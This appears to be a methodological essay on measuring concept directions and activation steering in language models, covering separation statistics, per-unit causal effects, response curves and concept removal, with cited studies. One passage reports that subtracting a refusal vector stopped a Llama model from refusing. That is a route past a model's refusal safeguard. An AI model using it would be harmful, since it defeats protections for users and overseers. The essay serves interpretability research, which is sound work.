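The groups for A barely overlap, while those for B overlap heavily. The signal-to-noise ratio does not reflect this difference because A and B have the same total variance. The ratio is also much lower for C than for A, although the extra variation in C is at right angles to the vector and does not make the groups harder to tell apart.

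Real networks can resemble C, as *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) found in encoders that learn without labels, mostly from images. During training, the variance along the lines between class means collapsed even when the total variance stayed large. The paper also proves limits on the error of a classifier that assigns each example to the nearest class mean. With many labelled examples, these limits depend mainly on the spread along the line between means. The total spread matters mainly when there are few labelled examples, because it makes the estimated means less accurate.

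The Mahalanobis distance between two groups is the length of their difference-in-means vector after whitening with the within-group covariance. It equals d' along the direction that best separates the groups, so it is never smaller than d' along the difference-in-means vector. *Decoding and geometry of ten finger movements*, a study of brain recordings, points out the advantage that this distance keeps growing as the groups move apart, even after a classifier has reached 100 per cent accuracy.

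Directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences and their mean, is the only one of these measures that depends on how the texts are paired. In the toy data, pairing (4, 5) with (1, 1) and (6, 3) with (3, −1) gave an agreement of 1. If the second pair were about an unusual topic that added 100 to the first coordinate of both texts, the vector would still be (3, 4) and the agreement would still be 1, but d' would fall from 25 to 0.17. Politeness would still shift both pairs identically, but it would be hard to tell from one text's projection alone whether that text was polite.

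Scaling every activation by the same positive factor leaves all four measures unchanged, which removes a large obstacle to comparing models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the average variance per coordinate within a class was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A shift of 1 in a typical coordinate is therefore about ten standard deviations in the Llama model and about a seventieth of one in the Gemma model.

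### Separation and steerability

Braun and colleagues found that both d' and directional agreement predict how well a vector steers. Among their 36 datasets, those with higher values tended to have larger average effects and a smaller share of test questions on which steering moved the score the wrong way. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent. The two groups of activations formed tight, separate clusters along the vector for the most steerable behaviours but overlapped for the least steerable.

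These results come from one model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets, of which 26 covered personality and attitudes, five covered truthfulness and seven covered safety. They computed the vector and the separation measures from half of each dataset, and the steerability slope from the other half. Each combination of dataset and layer counted as one observation.

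The correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and steerability was 0.76 over all the models, and between 0.69 and 0.82 within each one. It was 0.74 after the researchers removed average differences between either layers or datasets, though the rank correlation was only 0.56 in the case of datasets. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so there are far fewer independent observations than combinations of dataset and layer.

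Bhattarai and Alhanai call the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor. It did better than directional agreement in five of the six models by ordinary correlation, but directional agreement did slightly better in all six by rank correlation, so the choice between them matters little in these data.

A more serious problem is that they steered with multiples of the raw vector, as Braun did, so the vector's length affects both the predictor and the outcome. For the 26 personality and attitude datasets, they also reported how well squared length alone, not divided by the variance, predicts steerability.

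| Model | Correlation with steerability, squared length | Correlation with steerability, signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | 0.65 |

In the Qwen and Gemma models, squared length alone predicts steerability fairly well, and in Qwen 3 4B it does better than the ratio. In the Llama models it has almost no linear relation to steerability, although the rank correlations are 0.49 and 0.44.

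Dividing by the variance clearly helps in most models, but some of the improvement may come from rescaling the layers rather than from accounting for noise. The observations come from many layers, and activations usually get longer and more variable with depth. Dividing by the total variance puts the layers on a similar scale, much as dividing by the squared activation norm would. Comparing the two corrections directly, using pushes of equal relative length, would show how much of the improvement comes from this rescaling.

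*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict these findings, but it does not test d' or the signal-to-noise ratio. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception and imitations of public figures, and had GPT-4.1 score its free-form answers. The correlation between separation and the average trait score was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, they did not divide separation by the spread, and the paper describes separation inconsistently, sometimes as a difference between activations and sometimes as a difference between trait scores. They also measured the trait's level under steering rather than the change that steering caused. The result is still a reason for caution about free-form text.

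Bas and Novak also found that the raw activation difference shrank as they added examples, while steering improved. Sampling error would produce this pattern.

### Recovering a known direction

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that separation predicts steerability because it indicates how closely the estimated vector matches the model's true direction for the behaviour. Nobody knows the true direction in a real model, so they created artificial activations, each the sum of a target feature and 20 to 120 active background features. The target feature was stronger on average in the positive group, by an amount that varied between runs. Over 6,000 runs, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between the estimated vector and the true direction. The ratio was only weakly related to the number of active features (−0.33) and had no detectable relation to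 how much the feature directions overlapped.

The high correlation is close to a mathematical necessity. The background features had the same distribution in both groups, so apart from the small overlap between features, only sampling error could turn the vector away from the true direction. With n independent examples per group, the formulas for sampling error from earlier give approximately

cosine with the true direction = √(1 − 1/(n × signal-to-noise ratio))

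Every run used 400 pairs, so the expected cosine depends almost entirely on the ratio.

The formula helps when sampling error is the main problem, but it doesn't detect confounds. In the earlier example, a topic difference of length 12 at right angles to a concept of length 5 gave a vector of length 13. If the spread within each group stays the same, the topic difference makes the signal-to-noise ratio almost seven times as large but lowers the vector's cosine with the concept to 0.38.

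### Small samples still inflate the result

With n texts in each group and no true difference between the groups, sampling error gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1/n. That is 0.05 with 20 texts per group and 0.002 with 500, so a meaningless contrast measured on 20 texts per group can score far higher than a real one measured on 500. Subtracting 1/n approximately removes this bias when the groups are independent and equal in size. In paired data, the ratio expected by chance is usually lower, because the two texts in a pair share some of their variation.

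The bias can be much worse if the researcher measures d' on the texts that produced the vector. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, 20 texts per group and no true difference, the vector has a length of about 20 and the spread along it is about 1, so d' is also about 20. The two groups seem perfectly separated, but d' on new texts would be close to 0.

Braun calculated d' from the same activations used to compute the vectors. The inflation was probably much smaller there, since the groups for the least steerable behaviours still overlapped. Calculating d' on new texts is safer, although the result tends to be slightly too low because the estimated vector does not point in exactly the right direction. With 500 texts per group and a true d' of 5, the example would give about 6.4 on the original texts and 3.9 on new ones.

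For the Mahalanobis distance, the covariance matrix is a further source of error. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, derived a correction for the squared distance D² between two groups of brain recordings. With N coordinates and n examples per group, it is

corrected D² = D² × (2n − N − 3)/(2n − 2) − 2N/n

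The multiplication corrects for inverting an estimated covariance matrix, and the subtraction corrects for squaring a noisy difference. The formula assumes normal distributions, and the matrix can be inverted only if n is greater than (N + 2)/2. With 4,096 coordinates, each group needs more than 2,049 texts. Even with 4,096 texts per group, two groups with no true difference would seem about 2 standard deviations apart without the correction.

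In simulations with 50 neurons and 250 trials per stimulus, the corrected estimate had an error of 11 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for a decoder tested on separate trials. With fewer trials than neurons, the decoder could be more accurate. Studies of language models often have fewer texts than coordinates, so the correction is rarely practical for them.

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) addresses the same problem with shrinkage, while *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) avoids inverting a covariance matrix by dividing the distance between the means by an overall measure of spread within the groups. The crossnobis estimator avoids the bias from squaring a noisy difference, but according to *Representational models*, errors in the covariance can still scale the distance up or down.

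### Narrow spread can come from the texts

A high d' may reflect uniform prompts rather than anything about the model. Suppose a researcher replaces varied polite and blunt requests with requests built from one template. If the gap between the means stays the same and the standard deviation halves, d' doubles and the signal-to-noise ratio can quadruple, although the model is unchanged. Braun's instruction prompts raised directional agreement in a similar way.

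These measures therefore capture how distinctly a concept stands out in the chosen texts. This is closest to the sense of "strongly held" that refers to how reliably someone could read the concept from the activations. A fair comparison between deception and flattery would need texts equally varied in topic, wording and format. Testing both vectors on texts with new wording would also help show whether the separation depends on a template.

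These measures all depend on the difference between the means, so they can also miss a concept that is present in another form. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that has the same average activation for hateful and harmless text, but varies much more for one than for the other. The paper checked for this by comparing covariance matrices. For hate speech, neither the means nor the covariances reliably distinguished the classes.

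A direction that separates two classes well may not be good for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* also tested its family of directions for steering, adjusting the pushes so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models tested, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference in means than the directions that separated the classes best. A direction with a high Mahalanobis distance between the classes may therefore hardly change the model's behaviour.

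## Causal effect per unit of perturbation

To measure causal effect per unit of perturbation, a researcher moves an activation a known distance along a concept's direction, measures how much a chosen output changes, and divides the change by the distance. Length, separation and directional agreement instead describe activations that a model produces without intervention.

### How to calculate it

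1. Divide the concept vector by its length to get a unit vector u.
2. Choose a unit of distance and a size s for the push.
3. Replace the activation h with h + su, at a stated layer and stated tokens.
4. Measure one named output with and without the push. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the score for one answer minus the score for another, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities.
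5. Divide the change by s, and average over many prompts.
6. Repeat with random directions and pushes of the same size.

Suppose the deception vector at some layer has length 8, and each unit added along its direction raises the logit difference by 0.05. Adding the whole vector then raises the logit difference by 0.4. The flattery vector at the same layer has length 2, but each unit added along its direction raises its logit difference by 0.6, so adding the whole vector raises it by 1.2. The flattery vector is a quarter as long but has three times the effect, because the model is 12 times as sensitive to its direction.

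The result depends on the unit of distance. The table describes the same deception push in four units. These values are for an activation of length 100, a push at right angles to it, and a standard deviation of 4 in the projections of ordinary texts onto the deception direction.

| Unit | Size of the push | Effect per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw length | 8 | 0.05 |
| Fraction of the activation norm | 0.08 | 5 |
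| Angle in degrees | 4.6 | 0.087 |
| Standard deviations of natural projections | 2 | 0.2 |

Raw length is good enough for comparing directions at one layer of one model, but not for comparing models, because their activations differ in scale. The other three units cancel that difference.

Measuring perturbations in standard deviations instead of raw length can also reverse a ranking. If ordinary texts vary along the flattery direction with a standard deviation of 0.2, the effect of flattery is 0.12 per standard deviation, which is less than the 0.2 for deception. The effect per unit of raw length measures how strongly the network responds to equal displacements, while the effect per standard deviation measures how much the ordinary variation in a concept moves the output.

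### Very small pushes

As the push shrinks towards zero, the effect per unit approaches a dot product:

effect per unit → ∇f(h) · u

Here f is the output as a function of the activation, and its gradient ∇f(h) lists how fast the output changes as each entry of h increases. If the gradient is (0.2, −0.1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the effect is 0.12 − 0.08, or 0.04 per unit. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, so a researcher can calculate this limit for any number of directions without steering.

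In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the gradient. By the same formula, a concept direction with a cosine of 0.1 would have more than six times the effect of a typical random direction, even though it is almost at right angles to the gradient.

Researchers used this dot product on image classifiers before language models became the main subject of interpretability. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes affect a network's "zebra" score, they train a linear classifier to separate the activations for striped images from those for random images. They then take the unit vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary and calculate its dot product with that score's gradient for each zebra image.

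The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this dot product is positive, so it ignores the size of the effect. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.01 on each of 100 images scores 1. A concept with a sensitivity of 5 on 90 images and −0.1 on the other ten scores only 0.9, although its average effect is about 450 times as large. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use the magnitudes instead.

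They also noticed that a meaningless set of images still produces a vector. To guard against this, they retrain the classifier, typically 500 times with different random images, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. Comparing a steering vector with random directions serves the same purpose.

### Steerability brings length back in

Steerability, the most widely used slope in work on language models, is not divided by the vector's length. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, and Braun later used it to rank datasets. Tan, Chanin and colleagues add λv to the activation, where v is the raw difference-in-means vector and λ takes seven values from −1.5 to 1.5. At each value they average the logit difference over the test questions, then fit a straight line to the averages.

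If the response really is a straight line, then

steerability = length of v × effect per unit of push

In the example, the steerability is 0.4 for deception and 1.2 for flattery. A third vector with length 1 and an effect of 0.4 per unit would tie with deception, although the model is eight times as sensitive to the third vector's direction as to deception's. Dividing steerability by the length of v gives the effect per unit, but only if the response is linear. The slopes are also measured over different distances, since a multiplier of 1.5 moves the activation by 12 along the deception vector and by 3 along the flattery vector.

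Because the seven multipliers are symmetrical around zero, the fitted slope has a simple form:

slope = (1.5 × D₁.₅ + 1 × D₁ + 0.5 × D₀.₅) / 7

where D₁.₅ is the average logit difference at λ = 1.5 minus the average at λ = −1.5, and so on. A vector that lowers the logit difference equally in both directions has a slope of exactly zero, the same as a vector that does nothing.

The average also hides large differences between prompts. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Some of this variation came from the answer format. In the training data, the positive answer was "A" as often as "B", or "Yes" as often as "No", but the models were still easier to steer towards one of the two options, and which one depended on the dataset.

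Steerability in the two models had a rank correlation of 0.77, so Tan and colleagues describe steerability as mostly a property of the dataset. Some of this agreement could come from vector length, because a dataset whose answers contrast sharply would probably give a long vector in both models.

### Why equal pushes have unequal effects

Near the end of a model, leaving normalisation aside, adding a vector u to the activations changes a token's score by the dot product of u with that token's row in the output matrix. If u is at right angles to that row, adding it doesn't change that token's score, however long u is.

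Jayadev Billa used this idea, called the logit lens, in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* to predict which concepts a researcher can steer. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. A layer's output alignment is the share of prompts for which the logit lens already gives the correct answer the highest score at that layer. Billa tested 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, using similar templates and numbers of prompts for each. For each concept, Billa steered with a difference-in-means vector and recorded the largest rise in the target token's probability.

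The rank correlation between a concept's peak alignment and this rise was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Part of that correlation comes from concepts with no alignment and no effect. Among concepts with an alignment above 0.1, the correlation was still between 0.84 and 0.93 in the three Qwen and Llama models, but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B.

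But the pushes were not equal, because Billa also added the raw vectors. The paper lists vector lengths for some concepts in Gemma-2-2B, so we can calculate the effect per unit of length. Damage is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities moved, on 50 unrelated prompts.

| Concept | Vector length | Rise in target probability | Rise per 100 units of length | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
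| Metal or wood | 132.8 | 16.7 points | 12.6 | 0.062 |
| Europe or Asia | 112.5 | 19.8 points | 17.6 | 0.059 |
| Day or night | 97.1 | 6.4 points | 6.6 | 0.033 |
| Mammal or bird | 57.8 | 13.2 points | 22.8 | 0.010 |
| Singular or plural | 38.4 | 5.0 points | 13.0 | 0.011 |
| Even or odd | 13.9 | 0.6 points | 4.3 | 0.002 |

The mammal vector is a little over half as long as the day vector but has twice the effect, so its effect per unit of length is more than three times as large. The even-or-odd vector is short and poorly aligned with the target token. When Billa passed it through the output matrix, more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than the target.

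Across the ten concepts with published lengths, the rise in probability has a rank correlation of 0.68 with length and 0.55 with alignment. The correlation between alignment and the rise per unit of length is 0.52. Ten concepts are too few to be conclusive, and their vectors may come from different layers, where a unit of length isn't comparable. But vector length could contribute to the high correlations across all 24 concepts. Repeating the experiment with pushes of equal relative length would test whether alignment explains sensitivity.

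Across 27 concepts, vector length predicted the damage (rank correlation 0.96) much better than it predicted the intended effect. Billa therefore also divides the rise in probability by the damage to get a measure called efficiency. This ratio is still biased towards short vectors, because for small pushes the damage, measured as KL divergence, grows with the square of the distance, while the intended effect grows roughly in proportion to it. Doubling a push therefore roughly halves its efficiency. The mammal vector has an efficiency of 13.8 and the Europe vector 3.3. Doubling the mammal push would make it about as long as the Europe push and lower its efficiency to about 7, so a factor of about two in the fourfold advantage comes from the shorter push.

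### Flat regions

The gradient only describes the response to tiny pushes. Tan and colleagues point out that a function can look linear close to a point without being linear over longer distances. In language models, the response to small pushes can also be unusually weak.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) shifted the activation just after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's in small steps, and measured the model's output at each step. The output hardly changed over most of the path, then changed quickly at a boundary. These stable regions were absent from untrained models, and their boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

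A direction that has no effect until the push passes some threshold can look unimportant if the push is too small. Suppose one direction has no effect up to a push of 5 and then changes the output by 1 for each further unit, while another changes it by 0.1 per unit from the start. At a push of 4, only the second has any effect. At a push of 10, the first has changed the output by 5 and the second by 1.

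Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measure how far a push has to go to leave the flat region. They turn an activation a by an angle α towards a direction without changing its norm:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d

where d is a unit vector, the part of the chosen direction that is at right angles to a. They usually do this at the last token of a five-token text, early in the model, then record how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moves. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this distance, taken as the median over 30 texts, exceeds a threshold.

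In preliminary experiments on three models, difference-in-means directions for language, programming language and gender left the flat region at much smaller angles than random directions did. Directions from sparse autoencoders behaved much like random ones. The difference persisted when the researchers added vectors instead of turning the activations, and when they measured the change in the output probabilities.

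Activations are anisotropic, so a random direction drawn uniformly from the whole space mostly points where they hardly vary. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore also average the activation differences between 30 random pairs of texts. The resulting vector is built like a difference-in-means vector and follows the natural variation of the activations, but it doesn't represent a consistent concept.

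Their main test compares single directions with mixtures. If the model responded only to the overall size of a push, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions would leave the flat region at the same angle as either one alone. In six models, mixtures of two difference-in-means directions left it at a larger angle. They describe this with an exponent p, which is 2 if mixing makes no difference and was about 2.3 for these directions. By their formula, an equal mixture then needs a push about 5 per cent longer. Autoencoder directions had smaller exponents that were still above 2, so they differ somewhat from random directions, whose exponents stayed close to 2.

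The penalty for mixing is small compared with the differences between single directions, whose sensitivity varied by a factor of up to about 70 when the response was measured by KL divergence. Even so, concept directions did not always have a larger effect than the random baseline. In Gemma-2-9B, the wealth and gender directions each did so on most texts at every angle, but sometimes on as few as 63 per cent.

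### What happens as the push grows

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the shape of the response in a simplified model. Each concept is a set of tokens, the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly, and it converts activations into token scores with a single matrix. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after texts with the concept, minus its average after the comparison texts. Adding α times the difference-in-means vector then changes the probability of z from P(z) to

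P(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ P(z′) e^(αM(z′))

where the sum covers the vocabulary. A token becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average M, weighted by the current probabilities. But steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so this average keeps rising and eventually overtakes all but the highest. Most tokens therefore become more likely at first and then less likely.

For example, suppose "joyful" has M = 3 and a starting probability of 1 per cent, "happy" has M = 2 and a starting probability of 4 per cent, and all other tokens have M = 0.

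| Push α | "joyful" | "happy" | Either word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| 1 | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| 2 | 56% | 30% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 16% | 99% |
| 4 | 93% | 7% | nearly 100% |

The probability of "happy" rises by 16 points between α = 0 and α = 1, but by an average of less than 1 point per unit between α = 0 and α = 4. The probability of either word follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle and flat at the top.

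The theory also covers how steering damages ordinary text prediction. The loss is lowest without steering, so for small α it rises in proportion to α². When α is very large in a real transformer, the steering vector swamps the original activation. Only the steering vector is left after the last normalisation, so the output no longer depends on the prompt.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 models and 12 concepts. The loss was U-shaped around zero and levelled off for large pushes, and the probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted. The share of generated texts that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except in some cases where the model began to produce mainly punctuation. The theory is less informative about a concept like deception, which has no set of tokens of its own.

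In longer texts, the effect often falls again at larger multipliers. Bas and Novak found that the average trait score peaked at low to moderate multipliers and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. This is consistent with the S-shaped curve, since a judge will not give a high trait score to text that makes no sense. Some formatting and style traits, however, benefited from stronger steering.

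They also report that vectors from larger training sets tolerated higher multipliers, with a vegan persona as the example, and attribute this to the vectors being more stable. But those vectors were also shorter, so the same multiplier produced a smaller perturbation, which could explain some of the extra tolerance.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that five traits responded to steering in three ways. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, moderate steering worsened performance, while stronger steering produced a stable new behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering suppressed the model's usual behaviour without replacing it. Neither vector length nor probe accuracy predicted which pattern a trait would follow.

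The paper concludes that whether the output stays coherent depends on the direction of a push as well as its size. One of its examples is weak evidence for this. At a multiplier of 3, the autonomy vector (length 10.6) still worked, while the output collapsed with the deference vector (length 28.5). But the deference push was then about 86 units long and the autonomy push about 32, so length alone could explain the difference.

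### Comparing effects at a single strength

Comparing effects at a single steering strength is unreliable when the curves of effect against strength have different shapes. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered models both in ordinary chat and as agents with tools. The difference is commonly summarized as the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat at the same strength. In all five cases that Pinto could score, this ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. In one case, with Qwen2.5-7B, it ranged from 10.05 down to 0.84.

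The ratio changes with the length of the push because it depends on both how long a push has to be to work and how large the effect can become. Suppose both settings have the same maximum effect, but the agent reaches half of it with a push of 5 and the chat model reaches half with a push of 10. The ratio is then well above 1 for short pushes and close to 1 for long ones, where both curves have levelled off.

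Pinto recommends comparing midpoints, the perturbation strengths at which each fitted curve is halfway between its two ends. For Llama-3.1-8B, the midpoint was 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the agent setting, so the agent needed a stronger perturbation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the midpoint fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the agent setting, so the agent needed a weaker one. Yet at one chosen strength for each model, the ratio of effects between the two settings was about 1.00 for Llama and 1.04 for Qwen, which makes the models look alike even though their midpoints moved in opposite directions.

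Midpoints also depend on units. In Gemma-3-12B the midpoint fell by 886, from 2,320 for chat to 1,434 for the agent, while in Qwen it fell by 12.4. The proportional drops are almost identical, since the agent's midpoint is 62 per cent of the chat midpoint in Gemma and 63 per cent in Qwen.

A fitted curve can also mislead if it includes strengths at which the text has broken down. In one case with OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response nearly reached its maximum at a push of 30, then fell to zero at 43 as the outputs became incoherent. This collapse dominated the fit, which put the midpoint at 37 and made the agent look much harder to steer than the chat model. The measured responses first reached half strength at a point that suggested the opposite, and Pinto excluded the case.

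### What the measure depends on

The measured effect of a perturbation also depends on which output is measured. Raising a token's log-odds by 1 raises a probability of 0.01 to 0.027, and a probability of 0.4 to 0.64. Effects measured in probability therefore partly reflect the starting probability, which is a reason to prefer logits. Billa attributes weak steering towards "she" to a starting probability of about 0.4, on the grounds that this left little room for improvement. But 0.4 is close to 0.5, where a given change in log-odds changes the probability most, so this explanation is doubtful.

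A distance or a KL divergence cannot be negative, so neither shows whether the perturbation moved the output in the intended direction. KL divergence also doesn't work for the gradient method, because its slope at zero perturbation is zero in every direction.

The effect of a steering vector also depends on the layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a vector from London to Paris had no effect at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, but at layer 22 it changed the completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". The best layer and strength also differed between models in the 17-model audit by Wu and colleagues. A small effect at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model is insensitive to a concept.

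The effect differs between prompts because the gradient depends on the activation. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific account in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. For each prompt, they draw a line from the current activation to one that would express the concept fluently. A steering vector has one part along this line and another perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part can help or hinder, depending on which other concepts it contains. They argue that a researcher can estimate its size, but not whether it will help on a given prompt. Their experiments on 100 concepts fit this account, although any nonlinear network would show some variation between prompts.

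Large pushes can also produce activations that no real text produces. If the projections of real texts onto the flattery direction have a standard deviation of 0.2, a push of 2 moves the activation by ten standard deviations. The response may then reflect how the network handles abnormal activations rather than how it uses flattery. In Billa's refusal experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subtracting half the refusal vector at layer 13 stopped the model from refusing, but subtracting twice the vector or more made its text repetitive. Keeping the projection after the push within the range found in real texts helps, although a projection in that range can still be abnormal in combination with the rest of the activation.

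Finally, a push may have little effect because later layers cancel it, even if they use the concept. A network that computes with features in superposition needs some way to suppress small stray components, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret flat regions as possible evidence of such error correction. The model may also have the same information at other tokens, so if a researcher pushes only the last token, attention can still bring in the original information from earlier ones. Experiments that remove a concept face similar problems.

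### Reporting a response curve

A researcher should therefore report the whole curve of effect against steering strength rather than a single slope. The curve should cover steering in both directions, from very small strengths to the point where ordinary text prediction clearly deteriorates. For each strength, the researcher should report the damage to text prediction and the results for random vectors of the same length, preferably including averages of random activation differences. The report should also show how much the effect varies across prompts and the share of prompts on which steering had the opposite effect.

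Three numbers describe most curves better than a single ratio of effect to perturbation size: the slope near zero, the perturbation size at the curve's midpoint, and the largest effect before the text breaks down. A report also has to give the layer, the tokens perturbed, the output measured and the unit of distance. When comparing concepts, it also helps to measure the intended effects at equal damage, since intended effect and damage grow at different rates.

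### Sensitivity to a concept and the amount of it present

Even a complete curve measures only how sensitive the output is to a concept. The activation's projection onto the concept's direction measures how much of the concept it contains. For example, when a model answers a question about baking bread, its output can be very sensitive to a refusal direction even though the projection onto that direction is close to the baseline.

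High presence can even cause low sensitivity. In the table for "joyful" and "happy", the first unit of push raises the probability of either word by 29 points, while the fourth raises it by less than 1 point. A text that already expresses strong joy may be near the top of that curve, where adding more joy barely changes the probability.

When the output changes roughly linearly with the activation, multiplying the activation's distance above the baseline along a concept's direction by the effect per unit estimates how much the concept contributes to the output on a particular input. If an activation is 4 units above the baseline along the deception direction, and the effect is 0.05 per unit, deception contributes about 0.2 to the logit difference. If an activation is only 0.5 units above the baseline along the flattery direction, but the effect is 0.6 per unit, flattery contributes about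 0.3.

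## From a represented concept to a pursued goal

Even if a concept contributes a lot to one output, the model may not pursue it as a goal. Anyone who reads a long vector for power-seeking as a strong desire for power is assuming four things:

1. The concept is readable, so a simple function can find it in the activations.
2. The model uses it, so the output would change if the concept were missing.
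3. It sways the model's choices between options as well as its choice of words.
4. It does this in many contexts, and even when the choice has a cost.

A vector's length is at most imperfect evidence of readability, because it leaves out the spread within each group. Testing the other claims requires separate experiments.

### What a vector for power-seeking measures

Suppose a researcher tells a model to play an assistant that seeks power, then an ordinary assistant, and subtracts one average activation from the other. A long vector shows that the model processes the two role instructions very differently, which it has to do to follow either one. The prompts may also differ in tone or topic, which adds length. As with the earlier fraud-screening model, a model that reliably refuses to help people seize power could have an equally long vector.

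Vectors built from the model's answers have a similar problem. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) used yes-or-no questions to steer towards traits such as a desire to create allies. Steering three layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the average probability of the answer matching this trait from 81 to 97 per cent. But agreeing with a statement about allies is much easier than forming an alliance, and Nelwan and Wicaksono claim only that steering changes the answers.

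A concept can also be readable from vocabulary alone. Barenholtz (2026) found this in *World Properties without World Models* using static word vectors, which summarise which words tend to occur together and are the same in every context. Barenholtz averaged the word vectors in each text and computed difference-in-means directions as usual. The pain direction separated sentences about pain from similar sentences with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. (AUC is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) Directions for twelve emotions did about as well on stories that never named the emotion.

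Language models did better on several of the tests, and the comparison doesn't cover experiments that change behaviour. But we can compute a pain vector from a table of word vectors and measure its length, even though the table makes no choices.

### Removing a concept

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers can delete it from the activations and see what the model gets wrong. For a unit vector u, removal replaces the activation h with

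h′ = h − (h · u)u

In the toy network, the polite request (6, 3) has a projection of 6.0 onto the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8). Removing that component gives (2.4, −1.8), whose projection onto u is 0. The result doesn't depend on the length of the original concept vector, because a vector ten times as long has the same u.

Zero may also be an unnatural value. The blunt requests average 1.2 along this direction, so removing it makes every request look blunter than the average blunt one. Setting every projection to 3.7, halfway between the groups, would also erase the distinction but keep the projections within the natural range.

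Elazar and colleagues introduced a test of this kind, amnesic probing, in 2021. They removed grammatical information from BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. They concluded that a probe's accuracy on a property does not show how much the model relies on that property. But their removal method repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the directions it uses, which can also delete a lot of unrelated information.

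Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with more precise methods. With the original method, they needed 779 projections to remove grammatical relations, and word prediction collapsed even when the directions were random. Mean projection needs only one direction per class, from the average of that class to the average of the others. The table gives the results for mean projection. Without removal, BERT predicted 94.1 per cent of words correctly.

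| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Share of most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.8% | 11.4% | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90.0% | 13.2% | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.4% | 31.8% | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

The probe predicted the broad part of speech most accurately, but removing it did the least damage. This seems to support Elazar and colleagues, though the comparison is not quite fair. Always guessing the most common label would be right 32 per cent of the time for the broad part of speech. If we measure readability as improvement over this baseline, it ranks the three properties in the same order as the damage. Removing the broad part of speech also deleted far fewer directions. Three properties are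 too few to show whether readability predicts reliance in general, but the two are clearly not proportional. The probe beat the baseline by 65 points for grammatical relations and 61 for the broad part of speech, yet removing grammatical relations reduced accuracy by twice as much.

### Was the removal larger than the control?

Studies that remove a direction from a model usually also remove a random one for comparison. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) found a direction linked to a behaviour it calls derailing. It reports that removing this direction from all 80 layers of a model reduced derailing from 21 to 9 of 50 responses in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction of the same length left 19 and 23 responses derailing, respectively.

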